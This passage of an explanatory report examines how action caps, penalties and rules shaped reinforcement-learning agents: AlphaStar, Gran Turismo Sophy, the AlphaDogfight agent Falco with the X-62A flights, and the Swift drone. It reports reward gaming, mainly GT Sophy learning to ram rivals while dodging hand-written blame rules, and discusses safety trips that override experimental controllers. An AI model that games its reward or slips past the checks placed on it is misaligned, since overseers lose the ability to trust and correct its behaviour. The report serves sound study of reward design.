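Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak speeds were now well below those of its human opponents. Its average effective rate was 183 to 211 actions a minute, depending on the race, against 165 to 205 for the humans. Its highest rate was 571 to 823, against 873 to 4,166 for the humans. The human maximum probably includes held-down keys, because nobody presses thousands of separate keys a minute. As in January, comparing peaks over whole games does not show who was faster in a fight. Korzekwa provides better evidence from replays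 that players believed to be of AlphaStar. In those he examined, its rate never exceeded 380 actions a minute and stayed below that in combat.

TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. It also made more obvious mistakes. In players' replays from that summer, it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings and crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one enemy unit. Fighting in narrow places had often worked in December. But the replays came from versions still being tested, and the slower speed may not have caused the errors.

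Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games did not test how easily a determined opponent could exploit AlphaStar, since players did not know whom they were facing and could not practice against it. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

### Performance under looser and stricter caps

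DeepMind also tested the action limit by training agents under different caps, in a simplified setting with one race, one map, less training and no exploiter agents. The agents' ratings are on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

| Cap, relative to the one AlphaStar used | Actions per 5 seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | about 5 | 1,419 |
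| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap barely affected performance, so the agents in this test did not need 22 actions in 5 seconds to play at their best level. Severe cuts made them play worse, but surprisingly, so did looser caps. By the paper's rating formula, an agent with the normal cap would beat one with no cap in about 59% of games.

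In principle, allowing more actions cannot make the best possible policy worse, because the policy could leave the extra actions unused. The drop in performance must therefore come from the policies that training found. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have learned to refine their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, a cap on actions changes which skills an agent learns as well as how fast it acts.

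The result suggests that more speed does not always make a StarCraft agent stronger. But it is weak evidence about the December matches, because the ratings come from games against other AI agents, and a burst of actions that another agent can counter may still overwhelm a human.

### Choosing what to cap and over what time

AlphaStar was rewarded only for winning, so training favored any advantage the caps allowed. The December caps limited the number of actions but not their accuracy, and they restricted the average rate more tightly than short bursts. The resulting policy acted sparingly most of the time, then used rapid, precise actions in the seconds that decided games.

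AlphaStar's action caps may have been loose because it learned by imitating human players. Boing Boing summarized a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who suspected that AlphaStar had copied players' useless clicks and could not unlearn them. A cap strict enough to rule out superhuman fighting would then also have crippled its ordinary play, because wasted clicks would have used up the allowance. Pietikäinen was guessing at DeepMind's reasons, but copying a limit from human totals is a real problem because those totals include wasted actions, and a policy that wastes fewer can do much more with the same number.

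Even under the stricter limits, AlphaStar had some advantages over people. It could select any set of units directly, while people rely on mouse clicks and prepared groups. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit this, because training kept it close to human play. But according to Scientific American, players watching its replays noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human.

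DeepMind imposed all these limits to make the contest fair, and Vinyals and colleagues do not report whether the slower agent took fewer risky fights. A cap meant for fairness can allow any burst of actions that humans can match, but a cap meant to prevent damage has to cover a period shorter than the damage takes to happen, regardless of how fast humans are. In StarCraft, that period would have to be under five seconds, because an army can be lost in that time.

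## Gran Turismo Sophy: penalties that taught racing manners

Gran Turismo is a series of PlayStation racing games with realistic car physics. In 2020, Sony's research company Sony AI set out to train a policy that could beat the best human players at Gran Turismo Sport, a game in the series. Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), as the policy was called, learned to lap faster than people within weeks. Learning to race alongside them was harder, because a reward for speed can be the same for a clean pass and one that shoves the other car off the road.

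Before GT Sophy, a policy rewarded for progress around an empty course had already beaten the fastest driver in a dataset of over 50,000 players (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020, *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). GT Sophy built on the same reward. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was faster than 95% of players in the reference data after a day or two of training. After at least nine more days, its average lap on the Lago Maggiore track about equalled the best recorded human lap. It chose its steering and throttle or brake ten times a second. Higher rates, up to 60 a second, brought no substantial gain, so rapid action mattered much less than it had for AlphaStar.

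### Why contact is hard to score

In top-level Gran Turismo races, as in real motorsport, judges called stewards review incidents and decide which drivers, if any, to penalize. The game then makes a penalized car slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Small accidental bumps are common and acceptable. The rules for other contact are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected each car's race in the next few moments.

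The game's collision signal showed when GT Sophy had touched another car, but not who was to blame. If GT Sophy is following a human closely and the human brakes for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the policy would, GT Sophy hits the car from behind. Stewards blame GT Sophy, although the human made the mistake by braking early. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess and Go, one player's poor move never earns the other a penalty.

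One of the journal's referees thought the etiquette amounted to a ban on certain collisions. In the published *Peer Review File*, the developers replied that which collisions are acceptable depends on context, and that their criteria for "unsportsmanlike" driving remained subjective.

### The reward, term by term

The designers set the weight of each reward term by hand, separately for each of three tracks. The fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, also had some rules of its own.

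| Term | How the designers calculated it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off the course | Fast laps |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course × speed squared (at Sarthe, × speed) | Stop the car cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Keep the car off the walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty (not at Sarthe) | How far the tyres slip away from the direction they point | Keep the car under control |
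| Passing bonus | Ground gained on nearby cars, minus ground lost to them | Encourage overtaking and defending |
| Any-collision penalty | Fixed deduction for touching another car, whoever is at fault | Discourage all contact |
| Rear-end penalty | Squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front | Stop the car bumping others from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty (Sarthe only) | Fixed deduction for contact that was probably the policy's fault | Reduce collisions without making the policy timid |

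The unsporting-collision penalty was an attempt to penalize GT Sophy for collisions that were its fault. It applied when GT Sophy hit the back or side of another car on a straight, and to any collision in a bend unless the other car had hit GT Sophy from behind. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so it tracks the likely damage better than the collision penalty in the Tartu driving project.

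The passing bonus was meant to make the policy take more risk. With the progress reward alone, GT Sophy learned to stay behind a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a serious collision. This caution came from the task itself and did not help it win races. The bonus changed that, but it also deducted points whenever a rival gained ground, which gave the policy a reason to block.

Some penalties do not make the agent slower. When Wurman and colleagues removed the off-course penalty in solo driving at Lago Maggiore, the lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps that stayed within the course boundaries fell from 98% to 90%. Avoiding other cars did conflict with driving fast, because every pass involves some risk of contact.

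### From timid driving to ramming

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the collision penalties changed. At first the designers penalized every collision, whoever caused it. Against skilled drivers from Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the policy braked too readily near other cars and gave way when they approached. Being near another car was risky because the policy lost reward even when the other car hit it. To show the effect, the designers trained a policy with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

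The researchers next tried to penalize only the collisions the policy caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. With every version of the rules, the policy learned to hit other cars without triggering the penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, GT Sophy was ramming opponents out of the way and blocking aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify it from a real race.

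The designers had a week to fix this. They chose a small penalty for any contact, which left no loophole, and added larger ones for the clearest offences. Raising the any-collision penalty alone had made the policy drive very timidly at Sarthe, so that track needed the unsporting-collision term.

A penalty for any contact had made the early policy timid, but a later policy could race with the same penalty. Sony AI attributes this change to better training opponents and greater skill at driving close to other cars. This fits the suggestion by Knox and colleagues that a penalty too heavy for an unskilled policy may suit a more capable one. A policy that can pass without touching other cars loses little by avoiding contact.

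### The July defeat and the October rematch

The first event took place on July 2, 2021. In solo time trials, GT Sophy beat three top drivers on three tracks, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. Four copies of GT Sophy then raced against a team of four of the best Japanese players. GT Sophy won the races at Dragon Trail Seaside and Lago Maggiore, but the humans took first and second at Sarthe, where points counted double, and won the event 86–70. The AI cars received two collision infractions and a warning, and the humans received one infraction.

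The ramming was largely gone, and GT Sophy was now too hesitant. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat at Sarthe to three faults:

- **A spin.** Each car used one policy for driving alone and a more cautious one for traffic. One car switched between them in the middle of a corner, and the traffic policy could not handle the speed it inherited.
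- **Slow pursuit.** GT Sophy lost speed when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger. It had rarely met this situation in training, and it relied too heavily on an input that merely indicated that some car was within 75 metres. The car that had spun later set the fastest lap of the night, with nobody near it.
- **Giving way.** On the last lap, one car passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, then braked and let him back through. Its training opponents had never been quick enough to retake a position, so it had little experience of defending one.

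Over the next 111 days, the team replaced the two policies with one larger network and removed the misleading input. They added practice at catching distant cars, trained against faster, well-behaved opponents, and used new tests to reject policies that slowed down or gave way unnecessarily. Wurman and colleagues mention only small changes to the rewards, so most of the documented work went into what the policy experienced in training.

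On October 21, GT Sophy won the rematch 104–52, taking the top two places in all three races, but it drove no more cleanly than the humans. At Sarthe it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. The designers had struggled to find a policy that behaved acceptably in the crowded start there, so they used a specially chosen one for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car in pole position hit a human driver's car in the first chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win. In a friendly race afterwards, GT Sophy used the less competitive starting policy for the whole distance and did about as well.

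The developers concede in the review file that a single race has no statistical weight. They rely more on internal tests, in which the October policies consistently beat the July ones.

### Removing penalties and changing opponents

Wurman and colleagues got the clearest evidence about sportsmanship by changing one part of the October training at a time. They trained five policies for each setting and raced them at Sarthe, with four cars against four copies of the October GT Sophy. They counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish.

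Policies trained without the any-collision penalty, or with no collision penalties at all, became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. These policies had the same network and practice as the well-mannered ones, so sportsmanship came from the penalties rather than from skill at racing. The designers had adjusted those penalties until human judges were satisfied.

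The penalties were not enough without suitable opponents. Policies that trained only against the game's built-in drivers were too aggressive and scored only moderately. The built-in drivers vary little, and Sony AI thinks the policies never learned to deal with anyone who drove differently. Policies that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept their distance and became less competitive.

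Pure self-play was also inadequate. Copies of GT Sophy brake at the same point, so a policy can follow them very closely without ever hitting one. The same gap causes a collision when a human ahead brakes early. The designers therefore trained GT Sophy against a mix of the built-in drivers and well-behaved policies from earlier experiments, so that it met cars that did not drive exactly as it did.

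Another set of tests, against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, measured only competitiveness. Standard training averaged 19.73 of the 39 points at stake in each race. Without the passing bonus, the average was 14.88. It was 16.73 when the designers both left out practice at slipstream passing, in which a car gains speed in the low-drag air behind another, and stored all driving experience together. GT Sophy's algorithm, unlike PPO, keeps old experience and learns from it repeatedly. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* explains that the normal version stored experience of each kind of situation separately and drew on these stores in fixed proportions, because the policy could otherwise temporarily lose a skill.

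### Human selection and the developers' caveats

People also shaped GT Sophy's manners after training. Policies kept changing slightly even after they stopped improving, so the team saved thousands of them. It filtered these by lap time, collisions and time off the course, then ran the best through tests and tournaments. A committee chose the finalists, and Polyphony's test drivers reported how each one felt to race against. One referee objected that human expertise had gone into everything from the reward to the choice of the final policy. The developers replied that this was one of the project's lessons, since AI systems that interact closely with people and need to respect social norms will require human involvement.

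Wurman and colleagues say that GT Sophy lacked strategic judgement. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when that left the opponent enough room to pass back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. The referee J. Christian Gerdes, who works on full-sized automated race cars, blamed similar behaviour in July on rewards that covered too short a distance ahead. The discount factor of 0.9896 per decision supports this explanation, because it gave a reward a minute away only about 0.2% of its full weight. Some of GT Sophy's apparent aggression may therefore come from giving too little weight to later rewards.

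GT Sophy also had advantages that made close racing safer for it than for a person. It knew the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind, and responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of a human's reaction time. It still set superhuman lap times after retraining with a delay of 250 milliseconds, but only when driving alone. How small a gap it could safely leave in traffic with human reactions remains unknown. The developers accept that racing real vehicles is much harder than racing in the game, where they had also turned tyre wear off. (Work on small real racing cars has had to deal with uncertain physics as well.)

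### Public versions and later research

Players could first race GT Sophy in February 2023, in a limited release on four circuits of Gran Turismo 7. It became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and version 3.0, part of a paid expansion, in December 2025. By then the aim was to give beginners as well as experts an enjoyable race. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that the company trained version 2.1 for more sportsmanship, but gives no collision figures to show whether this worked.

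A newer research agent had more trouble avoiding contact. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a policy that uses a camera view and the car's own motion sensors instead of exact data about its rivals. The researchers chose a version that had spent less time touching other cars than the worst human they observed, but in at least one test scenario it still spent more time in contact than the human champion it beat.

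In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write reward functions for an agent that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. A second model compared the resulting policies, and the best one became the starting point for the next round. A final policy passed only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy policies.

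All ten runs passed when one of the researchers commented on the driving after each round, and three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy. Only three of ten passed when a language model supplied the comments. Contact time is a crude test because it doesn't show who caused the contact. Human judgement is also inexact, since ten people familiar with the game agreed with one another only 78.5% of the time when they compared pairs of policies against the same request.

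## Simulated dogfights and the X-62A: head-on attacks and flight safety rules

Sony AI had to write racing etiquette into Gran Turismo Sophy's reward because the game could not evaluate it. Fighter pilots have written rules for how close two aircraft may come in training and when an attacker must stop shooting. A simulated air-combat contest in August 2020 left those rules out, and the winning agent made attacks that the rules forbid. In 2022 and 2023, agents from the same research programme flew a real fighter with pilots on board and the rules in force.

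### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to convince fighter pilots that software could handle a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft that can see each other. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter using only its gun. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven teams and then defeated an F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he lasted longer each round but never hit Heron's agent, Falco.

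The runner-up, Lockheed Martin, published a detailed account of the rules and of its own agent. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that nobody had to fire simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

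(3000 − d) / 2500,

which gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Closer than that, the gun did nothing. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and after five minutes the fight was a draw. Collision was not among the listed ways to lose.

The contest's reward counted only damage dealt, and an untrained policy almost never deals any. Lockheed therefore designed denser rewards for three policies, then trained a fourth policy, the selector, to choose among the three ten times a second.

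| Policy | Position that earned reward | Gun reward | Penalty for getting too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Behind the opponent and pointing at it | Same weight at all distances in range | Only when chasing from behind |
| Aggressive shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any side | Higher at close range | None |
| Conservative shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any side | Same weight at all distances in range | None |
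| Selector | Pointing at the opponent from any side | Same weight at all distances in range | None |

Both shooters learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. The only penalty for getting close was meant to stop the agent from overshooting its target, not to prevent collisions.

By contrast, all four of Lockheed's policies lost reward for flying low. The penalty began at around 1,300 feet, well above the altitude at which they would lose the fight. Trained with this reward, the agent that Lockheed entered learned a safety margin. In 300 evaluation fights against three opponents, it never lost by flying too low, while its opponents did so eight times.

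The three lower-level policies also discounted the future heavily. They acted 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward or penalty five seconds away counted for about 8% of its full value.

### Why flying straight at the enemy paid

Falco would immediately turn towards its opponent, fly directly at it while firing, and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reported that some fights ended in a single pass.

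The damage formula helps explain this. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cross the scoring zone, from 3,000 feet apart down to 500, in about 1.4 seconds, and would collide 0.3 seconds later. Because damage rises as the distance shrinks, an agent that turns away at 800 feet gives up the 23% of the available damage that lies in the last 300 feet of the zone.

Lockheed's agent tended to do this. In the final against Heron, it stopped attacking inside about 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept coming. Lockheed's agent usually did not survive the first exchange of fire, so it never got to use that position. Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this caution. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that the agents would gain more experience of shooting, and with that much health a good position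 is worth more than immediate damage.

In a head-on pass, both aircraft can hit each other, so the one with better aim wins. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a Heron engineer said that Falco gained its advantage in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped outside the cone. He also credited Falco's training, which took about five weeks and pitted it against a league of 102 agents with different rewards and ways of controlling the aircraft. If Heron penalized closeness in Falco's own reward, the penalty was too weak to prevent these attacks.

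Falco's victories were often narrow. Pope and colleagues write that it typically finished its fights against Lockheed with little health left. Over the whole event it killed 213 computer opponents and died 16 times, so it lost 7% of the fights that ended in a kill. That is an excellent tournament record, but a real aircraft facing the same odds would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving ten such fights.

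### The rules that human pilots follow

The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020) set the training rules in force at the time. Fighters normally had to stay at least 500 feet apart. When two aircraft approached head-on, each had to pass to the right unless that would make their paths cross. Once the aircraft were within 9,000 feet of each other, an attacker also had to stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which includes every head-on attack. The contest's gun worked only within 3,000 feet, so no head-on shot could have scored under this rule.

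Pilots may therefore fly towards each other in training, but they may not press a head-on gun attack as Falco did. The rules also set a floor of 5,000 feet above the ground for unrestricted manoeuvring, five times the contest's floor.

Besides the risk of collision, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The published contest rules don't mention this hazard. A simulated aircraft also returns undamaged for the next fight, like a dead hero in Dota 2, so Falco could trade damage freely as long as it usually came out ahead.

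Banger began the match by following the training rules and said afterwards that the agent had not been bound by them. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that the agent exploited habits he had formed under those rules. Banger abandoned some of those habits in later rounds and still lost, so the rules cannot fully explain his defeat. A rematch with both sides under the same rules would have shown how much the rules mattered.

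### The case for the tactic

Falco broke no rule of the contest. Training rules exist to keep pilots alive in practice, and a tactic that would be unacceptable there might still work in combat. In Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Heron's side similarly argued that an attack can be effective even if it frightens pilots. Falco also did more than attack head-on. A Navy squadron commander writing for The War Zone singled out its efficient use of energy as well as its accurate shooting from in front of its opponent.

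The attack also suited Falco because the simulator supplied the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. Like OpenAI Five, Falco therefore needed less margin for error than a human would. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called Falco's targeting "superhuman" but told Aviation Today (2020) that nobody has such information in real combat.

This defence is reasonable for the contest but does not apply to a real aircraft, where an error of 100 feet in the opponent's estimated position would eliminate Falco's smallest reported margin. Pope and colleagues suggest that their own agent would make a better wingman where self-preservation matters. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and their agent also beat the human pilot 5–0, partly with aggressive head-on shots.

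### The move to a real fighter

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights in which dogfighting agents controlled the aircraft, in December 2022. Four organizations supplied different agents, which fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot stood by to take over. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems.

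The first dogfight against a human-piloted F-16 followed in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have closed that gap in 1.1 seconds. The distance was still four times the 500-foot minimum in the 2020 rules and twenty times Falco's smallest reported gap.

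Engineers revised the agents often, making more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Frequent changes would normally be hazardous because a new version may behave differently from the one that just flew safely. The aircraft's "safety trip system" made them acceptable. Such a system disconnects experimental software and returns control to the pilots when the aircraft leaves set limits. An official quoted by the laboratory said this let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

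### Rules in training and limits in the aircraft

One of the X-62A agents' two protections against dangerous flying came from training. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents taught themselves through "billions" of simulations that included rules of engagement. This could teach them restraint, but only if they were penalized for breaking a rule. DARPA's announcement of the 2022 flights does not describe the agents' rewards, so a violation may have brought a small deduction, ended the episode or had some other effect.

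The other kind was outside the policy. The safety trips were an imposed limit, and the safety pilots could also disengage the agent independently. Edwards Air Force Base explains that the lack of independent control was one reason machine learning had previously been prohibited in this role. (Engineers call the general approach, in which a trusted backup watches over an untrusted controller, runtime assurance.)

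Pilots can also follow rules that depend on communication. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), which replaced the earlier rules before the 2023 dogfights, a call of "knock it off" requires every aircraft to stop manoeuvring and move apart. People in the cockpit can act on the call even if the agent hasn't been taught what it means.

### What officials reported, and what they withheld

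Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported DARPA's statement that the agents never violated the training rules that embody airmen's safety and ethical norms. Breaking Defense (2024) reported a similar statement from a DARPA video. Both reports rely on DARPA's claim about its own programme, which outsiders would need the flight data to check.

Edwards adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. If so, the good record did not depend on pilots rescuing the aircraft. But the statement does not cover the automatic trips. If those were frequent, some of the restraint came from the aircraft rather than the agent.

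The record also covers only 21 flights. Even if a single unchanging agent had flown all of them without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. But the agents kept changing, and not all of the flights were dogfights, so the record is even weaker evidence about any one version.

Officials have been least open about who won. Hefron declined to give the results of the first dogfights because they were classified, and told Breaking Defense that asking who won missed much of what the tests had achieved. But Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots, after about two dozen similar flights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, judged the agent roughly as good as experienced pilots after riding in the aircraft, according to Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly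 equal in skill*.

Without the results, nobody outside the programme can tell how much performance, if any, the agents lost by obeying the rules. Running the same agent in a simulator with and without the rules would show this without risk to anyone.

### Flights in 2026

AI agents now routinely fly mock dogfights, and the next goal is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown one of a group of converted standard F-16s with a human supervising. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the X-62A is getting a better radar and more computing power and still carries safety pilots.

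In the most relevant new test, agents located airborne targets with an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Sensor data is less certain than the exact positions that Falco received, so a safe agent should keep a larger distance. The number of intercepts does not show whether these agents did. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed the agents' commands only within limits that its users set.

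## Swift: a champion racing drone that ignored its position in the race

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots steer drones through a course of gates at more than 100 km/h while watching live video from the drones in headsets. In 2022, Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots head to head. Unlike Falco, the simulated fighter agent, which always had its opponent's exact position, Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind.

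### From camera images to thrust

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes a system with two parts. The first estimates where the drone is, and the second, a policy trained with PPO, controls how it flies.

Swift carried a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Tracking software combined their data to estimate the drone's motion, but the estimate drifted in fast flight because motion blur made the software lose track of visual features. To correct the drift, a neural network located the corners of the gates in the camera images, and Swift calculated its position from these corners and a map of the course. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merged this position with the tracking estimate.

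The policy was a small network with two layers of 128 neurons. Its inputs were the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and its own previous command. It output a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands human pilots give, and an ordinary flight controller turned these into motor speeds.

Training in simulation took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then made three flights with the real drone on the track, about 50 seconds in all, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They used the recordings to model the errors in the onboard estimates and the simulated physics, added these models to the simulator and trained the policy further. In simulated tests with realistic errors, the retrained policy finished laps that a policy trained on randomized physics could not. During the races, Swift used only its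 onboard sensors.

### What the reward paid for

At every step, the reward combined four terms:

- a reward for progress, proportional to how much closer the drone had come to the centre of the next gate
- a bonus for pointing the camera at that gate, because seeing it made the position estimate more accurate
- a deduction for rapid rotation and for abrupt changes of command
- a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted flight space, which also ended the episode.

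None of these terms includes time, and the progress rewards for a lap add up to the same total at any speed. A faster drone still earns more reward because an episode lasts at most 1,500 steps, and it passes more gates within that limit. Discounting also favours speed because it makes earlier progress worth more.

When Swift crashed, it lost the 5 points and everything it would have earned in the rest of the episode. Its situation was therefore like that of the imaginary racer who forfeits the lap by crashing and becomes more careful as it has more to lose. But the policy did not receive the lap number, the elapsed time or the gap to the other drone, so it could not distinguish the first gate of a race from the last.

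### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The track had seven gates in a space 30 metres long, 30 metres wide and 8 metres high. A lap was 75 metres, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover and Thomas Bitmatta, who had both won international titles, and the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper. They had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift in weight, shape and propulsion.

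Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one, which Vanover flew. A racer with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 of 25, Swift's total, about 21% of the time, so the record shows that Swift was a match for the champions, but not that it was better.

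Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. Excluding the eight races it lost to collisions, Swift won 15 of 17.

Swift gained time in tight turns and at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average. Its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. The pilots had a faster camera, which took 120 images a second to Swift's 30, and they were much better at recovering from mistakes. The rules let a racer continue after a crash if the drone could still fly, and human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on. Swift had not learned to recover because every training episode stopped at the first collision, so a bump that delayed a human by only a second or two could lose Swift the race.

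In solo time trials, Swift's laps were faster on average than the human pilots' and varied less in time. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that human pilots decide on each lap whether to push for speed, and can slow down when they have a clear lead to reduce the risk of crashing. But the time-trial data include laps from the practice week, so some of the variation in the pilots' times probably comes from mistakes and from learning the track.

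### Racing for time and racing to win

Swift always aimed for the fastest expected completion time. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it may therefore have risked too much when leading and too little when behind. This is because every tenth of a second saved counts equally toward that objective, even though it matters in a race only if it changes who finishes first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that our drone and an opponent are starting the last lap, which the opponent is certain to complete in 6.0 seconds. Our drone can choose among three paces. A crash counts as 4 seconds lost when we calculate expected time, but in the race itself it means defeat.

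| Pace | Lap time | Crash chance | Expected time | Chance of winning, 0.5 s ahead | Chance of winning, level | Chance of winning, 0.5 s behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6.2 s | 1% | 6.24 s | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 5.8 s | 5% | 6.00 s | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| All-out | 5.4 s | 40% | 7.00 s | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A racer that minimizes expected time flies at the normal pace in all three situations. The leader should slow down, because even the careful lap is quick enough to stay in front and removes four-fifths of the crash risk. The racer half a second behind should go all out, because it is certain to lose at any other pace, even though a 40% chance of crashing makes its expected time much worse.

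Changing the crash penalty doesn't solve this, because any single penalty produces a single pace, whether the racer is ahead or behind. If a crash counts as 20 seconds lost, the careful pace has the best expected time, and the racer loses whenever it starts the lap level or behind. Lowering the penalty to 1 second makes the all-out pace best, so the racer risks crashing even when it has a safe lead.

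Rewarding the policy for winning would not be enough either, unless it could also observe the gap. If the three situations were equally common and the racer could not tell them apart, its best choice would be the normal pace, which wins 63% of the time. A racer that knew the gap could win 85% of the time, flying carefully only when that helped it win. It would also crash more often than one that always flew at the normal pace, because its all-out laps would add far more crashes than its careful laps would prevent.

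It is hard to say how much ignoring its position hurt Swift's results. Flying harder when behind might have saved the two races it lost on speed. Slowing down when ahead might have prevented some of the four gate collisions, but Kaufmann and colleagues do not report whether Swift was leading when they happened. The four collisions with opponents are a separate problem, because Swift cannot avoid drones it does not detect.

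### A rematch on the same track, without motion capture

Swift's short real-world tuning depended on a motion-capture system that few places have. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi rebuilt Swift's track in a hangar without motion capture and raced their drone there against Minchan Kim, a world champion (*On Your Own*, 2025).

Their drone used a model predictive controller instead of reinforcement learning. The controller repeatedly planned a few moments ahead, using a model of the drone's physics, to follow the fastest route, which software had calculated in advance. The designers chose the safety margin directly by aiming the route at the centres of the gates and assuming a maximum thrust of 3.8 times the drone's weight, although the drone could produce about 7 times its weight.

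The drone averaged 6.02 seconds a lap and Kim averaged 5.80. The drone's slowest lap took only 0.21 seconds longer than its fastest, while Kim's laps ranged from 5.05 to 6.89 seconds. So a very regular pace is not unique to reinforcement learning, and any controller that pursues a fixed goal and ignores the opponent is likely to show it.

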